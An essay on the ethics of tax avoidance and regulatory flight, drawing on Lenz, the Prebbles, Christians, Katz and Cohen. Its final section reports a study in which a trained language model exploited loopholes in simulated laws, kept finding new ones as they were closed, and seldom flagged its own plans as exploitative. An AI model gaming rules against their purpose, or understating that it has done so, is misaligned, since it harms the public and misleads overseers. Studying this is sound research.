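Before the move, the company made a profit of 100 million a year and paid 25 per cent of it, or 25 million, to the home state. It then transferred its patents to the low-tax country. The same people still make the same goods in the same plant, but the business at home now pays 80 million a year to use the patents. That leaves 20 million of profit at home, on which the company pays 5 million in tax. The other 80 million counts as profit abroad, where it is taxed at 5 per cent, or 4 million. The total bill has fallen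 from 25 million to 9 million. The home treasury has lost 20 million, of which the company keeps 16 million and the foreign treasury gets 4 million.

Tax authorities try to limit such fees by making related companies charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. Lenz (2018) explains in *Aggressive Tax Avoidance by Managers of Multinational Companies* why this is hard to enforce for patents. A company can transfer a patent to its subsidiary early, when outsiders can't tell what it is worth, at a price that ignores what its own staff expect. If the product then succeeds, the company can claim that nobody could have predicted it.

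Amazon used an arrangement of this kind from 2006 to 2014, when a Luxembourg holding company with no employees licensed Amazon's intellectual property to the company that ran the business, in return for large royalties. The European Commission decided in 2017 that Luxembourg had given Amazon unlawful state aid by approving the royalties, but the EU's courts later annulled that decision. Lenz cites an estimate that multinational companies shift about 40 per cent of their profits to low-tax countries each year.

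Some laws require courts to consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording. Under a 2016 EU directive, member states must disregard an arrangement if one of its main purposes is a tax advantage that defeats the aim of the tax law and it has no valid commercial reason. If such a rule catches the company, the company owes the tax and has no lawful saving to defend. Lenz calls such arrangements "abusive", and calls equally artificial ones "aggressive" if a court would not strike them down. The moral question is about aggressive arrangements, so the company's paper exit is assumed here to be lawful.

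### The Prebbles' case against avoidance

*The Morality of Tax Avoidance* (Prebble and Prebble, 2010) argues that defenders of tax avoidance rely on four mistaken assumptions. One is that people have a moral right to their pre-tax income, which the Prebbles reject using Murphy and Nagel's argument about property. The others are that avoidance harms nobody, that even evasion is wrong only because the law forbids it, and that we can work out our political duties without consulting the law.

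The harm is real but thinly spread. In *Should Tax Avoidance be Criminalised?*, a law dissertation that builds on the Prebbles' argument, Benedict Prebble (2011) points out that when some people avoid tax, others must pay more or accept worse services. Honest taxpayers may lose faith in the system and start avoiding tax themselves, while skilled lawyers spend their time on schemes that produce nothing. If the home state has 10 million taxpayers, the company costs each of them 2 a year, but many such losses add up. Prebble cites an estimate of £25 billion a year for Britain.

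Some of the company's 16 million may go to workers, since economists have found that workers bear part of the burden of corporate tax. But even if the whole loss falls on the public, that loss doesn't explain what is wrong with a paper exit in particular, because the home treasury would have lost all 25 million if the company had really moved its plant and staff abroad.

The Prebbles' point about law and morality is more promising. It draws on the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who thought that people have a moral duty to contribute to common expenses but can't tell how much they owe without a law. Similarly, drivers have a moral duty to keep their cars safe, and an inspection law specifies what that requires. On this view, tax evaders break a moral duty whose content comes from the law. In a later chapter, Prebble and Prebble conclude that because avoidance and evasion are factually similar,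 both are immoral in a deeper sense than breaking a duty to obey the law.

But if the law settles how much the company morally owes at home, and the courts accept its tax return, its directors can say the law has settled on 5 million. The factual similarity doesn't help much either, because a licensed driver and an unlicensed one may take the same car down the same road at the same speed, and only one of them breaks the law. To condemn the company on Honoré's grounds, the Prebbles have to show that the purpose of a tax law is part of what people owe under it, even when no court will enforce that purpose.

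### Reading the law honestly

A duty to obey the law might fill that gap, if obeying a law includes interpreting it honestly. An American case shows what this would involve. Lane Thomas, who lived in Louisiana, wanted a $350,000 motorhome. Louisiana's sales tax averages about 10 per cent and is due on vehicles at registration. Montana has no sales tax. Thomas set up a Montana company by post and had it buy the motorhome from a Louisiana dealer. He took delivery in Louisiana, and the company registered the vehicle in Montana, where neither he nor the motorhome had ever been.

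Thomas admitted that he had done this to avoid the tax, and he saved about $35,000. In 2014 the Louisiana Supreme Court decided in his favour, partly because the tax authority had pursued him and not his company.

The statute left open whether "registration" meant registration in Louisiana or anywhere, and Thomas chose the reading that suited him. An honest reader starts with the ordinary meaning of the words and stops there if they are clear and the result makes sense. If the words are ambiguous or produce an absurd result, the reader looks at what the legislators were trying to do, at earlier decisions, and at the rest of the statute. On that approach, the tax fairly clearly applied to a motorhome that a Louisiana resident bought and used in Louisiana.

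In court, a lawyer may press whichever reading favours the client, because another lawyer will argue the opposite and a judge will decide. Nobody argued the other side when Thomas planned his purchase. If he asked only what he could get away with, he approached the law much like an evader who counts on nobody checking. The duty to read the law honestly doesn't require anyone to pay extra, though. Someone who saves in a pension and claims the tax relief is doing what legislators hoped savers would do.

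Philosophers have never agreed that there is a general duty to obey the law, so the argument that one must respect a rule's purpose needs another foundation. Fair play may provide one for the company, which still uses the home state's roads and courts. If legislators had to write rules that closed every loophole, the rules would be longer and harsher for everyone. The company's smaller rival helps prevent this by following tax law as legislators intended, and the company benefits from that restraint without showing any itself.

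### Lenz's Kantian test

Lenz tries to derive the duty from Kant. Kant held that we should act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that we could will as a universal law. In his best-known example, a man borrows money on a promise to repay that he doesn't mean to keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man couldn't get his loan.

Kant's test does badly when critics apply it to tax avoidance alone. West, as Lenz reports, argues that if every multinational company cut its taxes as far as the law allowed, a society could still collect tax by other means, so no contradiction arises. It might tax consumption, for example. The Prebbles suggest that if everyone avoided tax, rates would rise until nobody had gained anything, and everyone would be poorer by the cost of the schemes. Lenz objects that this is a forecast of consequences, which Kant's test isn't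 supposed to depend on.

Very specific maxims also produce silly results. Not everyone who likes Bob Dylan could attend the same concert in Nuremberg, because the hall has limited seats, but it isn't wrong to go. Lenz therefore thinks a maxim has to describe a general type of action. He tests the practice of interpreting any law, whether on tax, safety, accounting or pollution, as far in one's own favour as the law allows. This also gives him a partial answer to West. A state can replace one tax with another, but people will have to interpret the replacement too.

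His test has four steps.

1. He states the maxim. When a law leaves room for interpretation, I will read it as aggressively as I lawfully can for my own advantage. I also want to go on using publicly funded services and a stable, just legal system.
2. He imagines the maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone with these aims acts on it, including judges, officials and opponents in a dispute.
3. He looks for a contradiction. In such a world nobody could rely on a stable and just legal system, so people who acted on the maxim would defeat one of their own aims.
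4. He reaches a verdict. It is wrong to act on a maxim that fails in this way, and aggressive tax avoidance is one instance of it.

The company would do badly in that world because its 80 million in fees depends on its patents. Those patents would be worth little if judges read patent law to suit themselves and competitors copied every invention whose description left room for argument. Lenz argues that even if the managers owe shareholders the highest lawful profit, this doesn't conflict with the general duty to obey the law, because shareholders have that duty too.

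Lenz admits that much depends on how he words the maxim. The company's managers could say that theirs is to press the reading that favours them and leave a judge to weigh it against the other side's. Everyone could act on that maxim without damaging the legal system, because courts already work that way. Lenz accepts this, and allows that the maxim also covers tax planning by people who expect the matter to end up in court.

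Not every company can use this defence, because a judge can weigh two readings only if the tax authority knows there is something to dispute. Managers can fairly claim to be arguing a case if the company discloses how it valued the patents, what its engineers expected of them and what the foreign office does. They can't claim this if they rely on a price that only insiders could question, because they are then counting on the authority not to challenge it.

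Lenz also considers a state with anti-abuse rules in every field and officials who enforce them well. Aggressive readings that stopped short of abuse would then do the legal system no harm, so his test would permit them. This extends West's objection to law as a whole. The test implies that companies may be more aggressive where the state is better at stopping abuse, which sounds odd but may be right. Footballers can leave fouls to the referee when there is one, but they shouldn't do so in a park game where players call their own. Tax falls between these cases, since officials check some returns and take many others on trust.

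### Who is responsible for a loophole?

In 1934 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". Defenders of tax avoidance have quoted him ever since, but he ruled against the taxpayer in that case, and so did the Supreme Court. She had created a company just to pass some shares to herself at a lower rate of tax, and had then dissolved it.

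In *Avoidance, Evasion, and Taxpayer Morality*, Christians (2014) cites Hand's remark as part of a long tradition of tolerating and even celebrating avoidance. She thinks critics who call avoidance immoral are blaming taxpayers for crossing a line that governments have failed to draw. Governments can draw it with anti-abuse rules and judicial review, and the public can demand to see how tax laws come about. In a later chapter, Christians adds that states have democratically created tax regimes that encourage avoidance.

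Christians also doubts that critics can find out what lawmakers intended. Companies lobby parliaments and take part in the informal work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states that shapes much of the world's tax policy. She suggests that one could reasonably conclude that many OECD members intend to tax very little that involves international markets. If so, the company's paper exit may be fully consistent with the spirit of the law.

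One arrangement can also fit one state's purposes and defeat another's. Lenz cites a study of Apple by Ting, who concluded that the United States government had knowingly helped its multinationals avoid foreign income tax. If so, Apple did nothing contrary to American purposes, but the countries where it sold its phones may have had different ones.

These difficulties are more serious for some laws than for others. It is hard to believe that Louisiana's legislators wanted residents to escape sales tax by posting forms to Montana. Whether the company defeats the purpose of its deduction depends on what parliament has done. Suppose the finance minister tells parliament every year that paper exits cost 500 million, and parliament keeps the deduction because it fears that companies would otherwise move their plants. Parliament has then accepted the loss, and the company doesn't defeat parliament's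 purpose. But if parliament has twice changed the law to stop paper exits, and advisers have twice found a way around the changes, parliament clearly wants to stop them.

Since March 2017, seven professional bodies have forbidden their members who advise on British tax to promote arrangements designed to defeat the clear intention of Parliament. Members don't have to guess at Parliament's intention where it is unclear.

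Christians's argument can also count against the company. She observes that businesses such as Apple and Starbucks pledge to obey all applicable laws without mentioning how much they influence those laws. If the company's own lobbyists helped draft the deduction, its managers are in a poor position to blame parliament for drafting it badly.

### Katz on form in law and morality

In *Ill-Gotten Gains* (1996), the legal scholar Leo Katz discusses "avoision", or conduct that seems to fall between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Many people feel that someone who exploits the form of a rule has cheated, because the result is the same as if they had broken it. Katz argues that people who accept deontological morality, the kind that includes side constraints, can't easily condemn those who exploit form in law, because deontological morality also depends on form.

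Suppose soldiers ask a man whether he knows where a refugee is hiding. He replies that he last saw her at the market on Monday, which is true, but she has since sent word that she is in his barn. His answer has the same result as a lie would have had. Yet people who accept an absolute rule against lying often think an answer like his is permissible, and they don't accuse him of using a loophole.

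Nozick's side constraints work in a similar way, since two people can bring about the same outcome while only one of them violates a constraint. Someone who accepts such constraints therefore can't argue that, because the company's paper exit costs the treasury as much as evasion would, it must be just as wrong. This is a further problem for the Prebbles, who rely on the similarity between the two.

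Still, people can abuse moral rules as well as legal ones. Suppose my wife is worried about my liver, so I promise her that I will give up wine, and then I take up whisky. I have kept to the wording of my promise, but she has a fair complaint, because we both knew its purpose. The man with the refugee in his barn had no such understanding with the soldiers. A believer in side constraints can therefore condemn keeping to a rule's wording when doing so defeats a purpose that someone else was entitled to rely on. The company resembles the whisky drinker if the purpose of the deduction is just as plain.

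### Inversions and corporate citizens

In a corporate inversion, a firm moves its legal headquarters to a tax haven without changing where it does its real work. Lenz reports that Godar, O'Connor and Taylor condemned inversions in a 2005 article by applying Kant's test to the maxim "reincorporate in another country to pay lower taxes". He objects that the maxim covers only a small part of aggressive tax avoidance, and that their conclusion depends on equating a corporate citizen with a human one.

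That second criticism matters for the company, which has moved its seat this way. If it were a citizen, its inversion would resemble renouncing citizenship to pay less tax. But a company has few of the features that might make citizenship a source of duties. The comparison also leads critics to the wrong complaint, because a person who gives up citizenship to save tax usually has to live somewhere else, and may do nothing wrong, while an inverted company hasn't actually left.

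Critics can make that complaint without calling the company a citizen. Lenz directs his argument at managers, who are people with their own duties, and it would apply equally to a foreign manager who had never lived in the home state.

### Leaving the reach of a purpose

The purpose of a rule usually covers certain people or acts in a certain place. A village sets a speed limit on its main street because it wants drivers to go slowly there. A driver who takes the motorway doesn't defeat that purpose, even if she chose it because she likes to go fast. A driver who races down the main street in a type of vehicle the village forgot to list does defeat it. Someone who really leaves a jurisdiction is like the driver on the motorway, while someone who leaves only on paper is like the driver of the unlisted vehicle.

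The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, drew a similar line for tax in the 1997 Willoughby case, which Benedict Prebble quotes. Taxpayers use a tax relief properly when they accept "the economic consequences that Parliament intended" for anyone who takes it, and they avoid tax when they get the reduction without those consequences. Someone who moves to Montana to escape sales tax, and keeps her motorhome there, has given up living in Louisiana, while Thomas gave up very little beyond some postage and fees.

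The founder passes this test if the purpose of the home state's tax is to collect from residents when they sell. The founder moved with their family and gave up a home, a circle of friends and the use of public services, as people ordinarily do when they stop being residents. They moved to save 20 million, but that motive doesn't make them a resident still, just as the driver's love of speed didn't turn the motorway into the main street.

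A critic could describe the purpose differently, as taxing every gain that builds up in the country, wherever the owner lives at the time of sale. The founder's departure would defeat that purpose, even if they had left completely. We can test this description by looking at how the state taxes newcomers. Suppose an immigrant arrives with shares that have already risen in value by 50 million, and sells them a year later. If the state taxes the whole gain, it can hardly maintain that gains belong to the country in which they built up. If it taxes only the growth since she arrived, the critic's description is more plausible, and the moral objection to the founder's departure is stronger.

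Other founders' moves are only partly genuine. A founder might rent a flat abroad for thirteen months, sell the shares, and return to the same house. This founder really was away, but a year abroad is a small sacrifice for 20 million. Legislators who wanted to tax residents probably didn't mean to exempt those who leave just long enough to avoid the tax.

The company does much worse at respecting the purpose of the rules. The home state taxes profits from business in its territory, and it lets firms deduct licence fees because a fee to an outside inventor is a real cost. The company and its subsidiary are one business, so the 80 million the company pays in fees stays within that business. The staff, plant and customers that produce the profit have not moved.

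If the company moved some real work, part of the saving would be unobjectionable. Suppose it opened a laboratory abroad, and its engineers there came to generate 30 million of the 100 million profit. Honest accounts would show 70 million at home and 30 million abroad, and the total tax would be 19 million. That saves 6 million on work that the home tax no longer covers. To get from 19 million down to 9 million, the company would still have to shift profit abroad on paper without moving the work that earned it.

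People don't always have the stronger complaint about the larger loss. The paper exit costs the home treasury 20 million and eliminates no jobs, while a complete departure would cost it 25 million and eliminate every job in the plant, but it can still be reasonable to object more to the paper exit. Suppose a gym charges 40 a month, or 20 for students. One member cancels, which costs the gym 40. Another enrols on the cheapest online course she can find, never opens it, and claims the student rate, which costs the gym 20. The owner may regret the cancellation more, but has grounds for complaint only against the member who posed as a student.

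Other taxpayers have the same kind of complaint against the company, and it can amount to a side constraint. If the purpose of the deduction is clear, and the managers are counting on nobody examining the price of the patents, they couldn't justify the scheme by giving the 16 million to famine relief, because the money comes from abusing rules that other people keep in good faith. But if parliament knows about paper exits and has chosen to tolerate them, little of the complaint remains.

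Even a genuine exit can defeat a rule's purpose if the rule protects people from harm that crosses the border. For example, if a plant moves across a river into another jurisdiction, its smoke can still reach the people on the side it left.

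## Harm that crosses the border: regulatory flight and tax competition

Suppose the emissions rule on the near bank limited the plant to 10 tonnes of soot a year, and the filter needed to meet that limit cost the owner 3 million a year. No such rule applies on the far bank, so the owner leaves the filter behind when moving the plant there, and the plant now releases 100 tonnes a year. The wind carries 40 of those tonnes back across the river, and some people on the near bank develop asthma.

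The move ended the owner's legal duty to fit a filter but not the moral duty not to make people ill, because that duty never came from the emissions rule. The owner owes it to anyone who breathes the soot, whether or not they are compatriots, and whether or not the owner ever promised them anything or used their roads.

Even people who think that leaving ends most duties tend to make an exception for harm that crosses the border. The legal scholar Seth Kreimer defends Americans who travel to another state to do what their own state forbids. *Circumvention Tourism* (Cohen 2012) quotes his view that they need only obey their home state's laws while they are there, pay its taxes while they live there, and refrain from attacking its institutions, for example by "discharging noxious fumes across its border".

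The near-bank state may also have a legal remedy. International law lets a state regulate conduct that begins abroad and takes effect on its own territory. The United States has used a broad version of this principle against foreign companies whose dealings abroad affected American prices. If the near-bank state uses the principle to ban the smoke, the plant's move is no longer a lawful exit, though the owner has the moral duty even without a ban.

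That duty doesn't require the owner to keep following the old rule. If a cleaner fuel reduces the soot reaching the near bank to a harmless level, the owner doesn't need the filter. The owner might also pay the residents, if Nozick is right that full compensation sometimes makes it permissible to cross another person's boundary. But money can compensate people more fully for dirty washing than for a child's asthma.

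### Which rules follow the traveller

Many of the rules that people move to escape differ from a ban on poisoning, because the conduct they forbid does little harm to people at home once it moves abroad. A helmet law protects the rider, so a motorcyclist who moves to a country without one mainly endangers himself. A Sunday closing law protects shop workers in the country that passed it, and perhaps a quiet day that people there value. A shopkeeper who reopens abroad no longer makes anyone at home work on a Sunday. But the people whom the emissions rule protects are still downwind of the plant after it moves.

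Cohen considers harder cases, in which people travel abroad for medical services that are crimes at home and then return. Parents in Baltimore take their two-year-old daughter to Sudan for genital cutting. While Ireland still bans abortion, an Irish woman has one on a Dutch ship in international waters. A Canadian couple pays a surrogate mother in India, where this was then legal. A man from Connecticut helps his dying sister travel to a Swiss clinic for assisted suicide.

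Cohen assumes, for the sake of argument, that each ban is justified at home, and asks whether the home country should also prosecute its citizens for what they do abroad. His answers concern criminal law, but they depend largely on whom each ban protects, so they also help with the moral question.

Cohen begins with an invented country, Murder Island, whose parliament has legalised murder. Two Americans, Ben and John, visit it, and Ben stabs John to death. Cohen thinks the United States should prosecute Ben, even if the islanders sincerely believe that murder honours the victim. He thinks the same, a little less firmly, if Ben kills a stateless man with no tie to any country. He leaves open what should happen if Ben gave up his citizenship just before the trip and regained it later. But Ben's citizenship affects only who may punish him, because he may not kill John whatever passport he holds.

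The bioethicist Guido Pennings would give travellers more freedom. He thinks a country can keep a contested ban on abortion or assisted suicide while letting people who disagree with it go abroad for the procedure, which shows "the absolute minimum of respect for their moral autonomy". Cohen calls this "Exit-light", because dissenters pay for a trip but keep their citizenship. He objects that it favours people who can afford to travel. A state could accommodate dissenters fairly by holding a lottery for permits to break the ban at home, but hardly anyone would accept a lottery for permits to cut girls, and a girl cut in Sudan suffers the same injury as she would in Baltimore.

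Pennings has a better argument when the ban protects the traveller. Cohen accepts that a home country has less reason to prosecute if it bans assisted suicide only to protect competent adults from their own choices. The trouble of arranging the trip is also some evidence that the patient has thought about the decision. But if the country fears that relatives or doctors will pressure patients, it has at least as much reason to worry about a clinic in Switzerland, where it can't supervise the doctors.

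Surrogacy raises a different problem because the surrogate mother lives in the destination country. Suppose Canada bans paid surrogacy because it thinks couples take unfair advantage of poor women, and a Canadian couple then hires a surrogate in India. Cohen argues that Canada may defer to India's judgement about Indian women, provided that nobody coerces the surrogate and that Indian politics adequately represents women like her. He limits this argument to worries about fairness, and would be less willing to defer if the arrangement caused serious physical harm.

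These conditions help with the 60 tonnes of soot that never reach the near bank. Far-bank residents can vote on emissions, and they get the plant's jobs, so they may reasonably accept some soot in return. The owner can give some weight to the far-bank parliament's decision not to regulate, unless the soot makes people seriously ill or the people nearest the chimney have no vote. Near-bank residents have neither the jobs nor a vote, so that parliament can't accept the soot on their behalf.

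The owner may also have escaped other rules. If the state on the far bank doesn't require guards on machines, the owner still shouldn't run saws that take off workers' fingers. A lower minimum wage is less clearly wrong, since prices differ between countries. Cohen notes that a firm that had to pay American wages in its foreign factories might be unable to compete with local firms. He takes that complaint seriously, but not the complaint of an American on Murder Island who is at a disadvantage because he may not kill.

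### Lost tax: a harm, or a benefit no longer given?

Critics of tax exiles often talk about harm too. In *Getting Real about Taxes*, Arlen and Burelli (2022) use "tax sheltering" to mean both evasion and avoidance. They argue that even legal sheltering can harm citizens by leaving the state less able to meet their needs. If this is the kind of harm the constraint forbids, the founder is in the same position as the plant's owner.

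To harm people is to make them worse off, but we have to say compared with what. Philosophers call this the baseline problem. The choice of baseline doesn't matter in the plant's case, because the near-bank residents breathe more soot than they did before the move, more than they would if the owner had stayed, and more than they would if the plant had never existed.

Whether the founder's move harms the home treasury depends on the comparison. The treasury has no less money than it had the day before the move, because it had not yet received any tax on the gain. It has 25 million less than it would have had if the founder had stayed and sold. But by that standard, a founder who stays and never sells does just as much harm.

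Critics could compare the treasury's position with what the founder's compatriots were entitled to. By that comparison, the founder harms them only if justice already gave them a claim to the 25 million. Sam includes this test in his conditions for taxing emigrants, which require the loss to be unjust as well as large.

Withdrawing help can be a harm. A guide who abandons walkers halfway up a mountain harms them, even though she only stops helping, because they went up relying on her. A large employer that encouraged a town to depend on it may similarly harm the town by leaving. The founder, by contrast, never invited anyone to rely on a sale that might not have happened.

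It is somewhat easier to argue that the company harms other taxpayers. Suppose the company uses public services that cost 8 million a year. When it paid 25 million in tax, it covered this cost and contributed 17 million to everything else. Now it pays 5 million, so other taxpayers have to pay the remaining 3 million. On these figures alone, they would be better off without the company. But its staff also pay tax on their wages, and some of them might earn nothing if it closed. The public therefore probably still gains from having the company there, so its critics have a stronger case if they complain of unfairness rather than harm.

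### Many departures, each too small to notice

The founder can also say that one departure makes no difference. If the home state collects 500 billion a year in tax, 25 million is 0.005 per cent of that, and no hospital will close without it. But if 2,000 similar founders left in the same year, the state would lose 50 billion, or a tenth of its revenue.

The claim that one departure makes no difference is a bad excuse when small losses add up. Suppose each founder who leaves reduces revenue by 25 million, and the health ministry closes a ward each time revenue falls by another 100 million. Every fourth departure then closes a ward. A founder who doesn't know how many others are leaving should therefore assume a one-in-four chance that their own departure will close one.

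People can also do harm together without anyone crossing a threshold. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits entering a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the bandits have plainly stolen the villagers' lunch and left them all hungry.

The example counts against the plant's owner. If forty similar plants stood on the far bank, each owner would be responsible for part of the illness their soot caused on the near bank. The fact that fitting a filter to just one plant would make nobody feel better would not excuse any of them.

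The beans example works less well against the founder, because the beans belonged to the villagers. If a country's surgeons all retired at fifty, they would also cause a great loss, but without taking anything that belonged to their patients.

### How readily people and profits move

In *Taxation and Migration*, Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2020) reviewed research on how taxes affect where people live. They found growing evidence that some high earners move in response to taxes, but warned against generalising because many of the best studies cover small groups, such as footballers and star inventors. One of the largest responses was in Denmark, which in 1991 began offering highly paid foreigners a low flat tax for their first three years. The number of foreigners who earned enough to qualify roughly doubled relative to the number who earned slightly too little.

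Those foreigners were choosing where to take a job, and people who are already settled seem to move less. *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (Young, Varner and colleagues, 2016) used American tax returns from 1999 to 2011 to follow people who reported an income of at least $1 million. About 2.4 per cent of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 per cent of the general population. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) estimates that raising the top rate of wealth tax in Scandinavia by one percentage point would eventually reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent. These averages can hide a few very expensive departures, since one billionaire may own as much as a thousand millionaires.

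A company can move its profits abroad without relocating any people. Lenz cites a 2018 estimate that about 40 per cent of multinational profits were shifted to tax havens. The researchers compared firms within those havens, found that foreign-owned firms reported far more profit per euro of wages than local firms did, and treated the excess as shifted. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, later estimated that multinationals shifted about $1 trillion in 2022, or 35 per cent of the profits they booked outside their home countries.

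Falling effective tax rates are weaker evidence of profit shifting than they seem. Lenz cites a calculation by the economist Gabriel Zucman that American firms' effective tax rate fell from 30 to 20 per cent between 1998 and 2013, and that about two-thirds of the fall came from shifting more profit to low-tax countries. But Lenz also cites a study covering 1988 to 2012, which found that the rate fell by about ten percentage points for multinationals and also for purely domestic firms, which can't have lowered theirs by moving profits abroad.

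Governments have tried to reduce the incentive to book profits in low-tax countries. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed in principle that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax wherever they book their profits. Many countries, including most EU members, began to apply the rules in 2024. If a subsidiary pays less than 15 per cent, its host country can charge the difference, and if the host doesn't, other countries can. The United States refused to accept the rules for its own companies, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American-based groups from most of them.

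If the company is large enough for these rules to apply, it pays 12 million instead of 4 million on the 80 million it books abroad. Its total bill rises from 9 million to 17 million, so the paper exit saves it 8 million instead of 16 million. The minimum tax reduces the gain from shifting profits, but it does not necessarily return the lost revenue to the home country. The low-tax country can collect the extra 8 million itself, in which case the home treasury still gets only 5 million.

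### Tax competition as a wrong between states

The philosopher Peter Dietsch, who developed his view partly with the political scientist Thomas Rixen, proposed two principles for judging tax competition. Under his membership principle, people and companies are members of the states whose public services and infrastructure they benefit from, and they should pay tax there. Under the second principle, which limits what states may do, a tax policy is unjust if it is strategic and also reduces other states' overall ability to decide how much they tax and spend. A policy is strategic if the state would not have chosen it without the prospect of attracting money from abroad.

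By this test, a country whose voters want low taxes and few public services may have them, even if this attracts some foreign capital. A country that taxes its own residents at 30 per cent and wealthy newcomers at 5 per cent probably fails the test. The company breaks the membership principle because it books 80 million in a country where it does almost nothing. The founder who has really moved will pay tax in the right country from now on, though critics can say the old country should still tax the gain that built up there.

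Arlen and Burelli also put the main responsibility on governments, but for a different reason. They are political realists, who start from power and conflict rather than an ideal of justice. In their view, a state needs revenue to keep order, and it needs order to pursue justice or any other aim. They borrow the "ethic of responsibility" from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that politicians must answer for the foreseeable results of what they do and fail to do. Politicians who let the tax base shrink therefore fail in their duty, whichever theory of justice is correct.

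Voluntary cooperation has not worked well. Countries that signed more agreements to share bank information lost deposits to those that signed fewer. Arlen and Burelli therefore want large states to jointly pressure small tax havens. They suggest that a few European countries could impose customs duties on Switzerland, or that the EU could threaten to expel Luxembourg. They mention that France blockaded Monaco in the 1960s, but don't recommend military action today.

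They are right that a single country can do little, but they overstate the danger to the state. They concede that current levels of avoidance may not yet threaten political order. One of their main examples, Amazon's federal tax rate of minus 1 per cent in 2018, has little to do with havens. They attribute that rate to American rebates, which Congress could have ended without putting pressure on any other country. Their warning is more plausible for poor states, which have less revenue to spare. Lenz reports that developing countries, along with the European Union, lose the most from profit shifting.

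### What is left for the person or firm

Even if politicians have the main duty to end tax competition, that doesn't mean everyone else may profit from it. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, whom Lenz quotes, tells companies to pay their taxes and not to shift profits to low-tax countries. A company can reply that it would lose business to rivals that do shift. That loss is real, and it may excuse some lawful tax planning that everyone in the industry does openly. It doesn't excuse the plant's owner, who has no more right to injure people to save money than the American on Murder Island has to kill.

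Someone can also be complicit in a wrong that others commit. If the low-tax country wrongs the founder's home state by offering newcomers a special rate, the offer is meant to attract people like the founder. But one more newcomer does little to sustain the policy, and the founder had no part in making it. This complicity gives the founder a reason to choose another country, though probably not one strong enough to be a side constraint.

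Obstructing the remedy is more serious. Arlen and Burelli describe how special interests lobby against bills that would give tax authorities more resources. Helping to fund this lobbying is no better than lobbying against a fair exit tax and then citing its absence.

The secrecy that some havens sell creates another kind of complicity. Arlen and Burelli cite researchers who posed as customers and contacted over 3,700 firms that set up shell companies. Many of the firms asked for no identification. Such services also attract drug cartels and corrupt officials who want to hide stolen money. A founder who lawfully uses such a firm isn't laundering money, but their fees help keep it in business, and its honest clients make the criminal ones harder to spot. The founder can easily avoid this by choosing a bank that checks its customers' identities and reports their accounts to the tax authorities.

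## How AI systems treat the wording and the purpose of rules

The company's managers probably paid advisers to find their paper exit. AI systems can now do some of that work. In 2021 the security expert Bruce Schneier began arguing that AI would find and exploit weaknesses in tax codes and other social rules, as hackers do with software. He considered this mostly science fiction at the time, but has since seen more and more of it.

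In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. If the score measures the wrong thing, the system learns to raise the score without doing the job. A cleaning robot that earns a point for every piece of litter it picks up might learn to tip over the bin so that it can pick up the same litter again. Researchers call this reward hacking. Laws have a similar weakness, because a threshold or an exemption only roughly matches what legislators wanted.

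### Training a model on old loopholes

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether large language models would exploit laws in the same way. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings. Thirty-two use real rules with loopholes that were later closed, such as American rules on share trading by company insiders. The researchers gave the model these rules without the later amendments. Another 20 are invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in fantasy worlds.

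In each setting, the model reads the rules, its role, and a list of what earns or loses points. It then writes six plans in ordinary language, and nobody tells it at any point to look for loopholes. A second AI system, the simulator, predicts each plan's outcome and scores it. A plan that breaks a listed constraint earns no reward. A permitted plan earns half a point, or a full point if it beats the best result so far, plus up to one point for its rank among the six. After each of the ten rounds, the system adds a constraint against every loophole that worked.

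The trained model found 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, and 91 per cent of its strategies matched one of those loopholes. In a setting about drug patents, it first found a way to delay competitors that Congress had stopped in 2003. It then found one that the Supreme Court had restricted in 2013, and later found others that only unpassed bills would close.

In Liu and colleagues' own comparisons, training seems to have added rather little to this behaviour, though they conclude that it emerges from training. When the same model wrote all 60 plans at once, with no training, it found 54 per cent of the historical loopholes. In the fantasy settings it did better without training (61 per cent) than with it (52 per cent). The model could probably reproduce some of the historical loopholes from news reports, but that is a less likely explanation for the fantasy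 ones. A model asked only to score as many points as possible seems likely to propose loopholes often, even without this training.

In *Import AI 460*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called the result "totally unsurprising". He regards the settings as tests of ability with a little moral ambiguity added, but he still expects automated systems to exploit many real institutions at once.

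### Closing the loopholes again and again

The researchers ran five of the historical settings for 100 rounds to see whether the model would run out of loopholes, but it kept finding them. By the end, it had found 65 in a setting where a traveller earns points for flying somewhere cheaply. Later plans often reused an earlier trick, changed just enough to fit the latest constraint.

However, the new constraints reduced what the model could gain. In four of the five settings, the score peaked early and then declined, and in four of them no plan in the last round passed. The simulated authorities responded to each loophole with another specific rule, whereas real tax authorities can often also use a general anti-abuse rule, such as the EU's.

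When the researchers multiplied the penalty for bad outcomes by twenty, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. Its built-in refusals rarely helped either, because it mainly refuses requests that sound harmful, and a request to maximise a score doesn't.

Liu and colleagues also asked the model to criticise its own loopholes, and it flagged only about 37 per cent of them as exploitative. A company relying on the model to check its own advice would therefore miss most of the problems. But the figure doesn't show that the model can't recognise a rule's purpose, because many people would see nothing abusive in a clever way to buy a cheaper flight.

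### What the simulation leaves out

The model earned points for payoff and never for respecting a rule's purpose, so its plans are weak evidence of how a system would behave if its developers rewarded restraint. It was also a model that anyone can download, much less capable than the leading commercial systems. Four other downloadable models found between 46 and 52 per cent of the historical loopholes, so the behaviour isn't limited to one model, but Liu and colleagues didn't test any leading commercial system.

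The same AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, ran the simulation and judged whether a strategy matched a real loophole. Its judgements seem fairly good, since it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sample cases, while the first two reviewers had agreed with each other on only 83. Liu and colleagues say their results show how such exploitation can arise but do not measure real-world economic damage.

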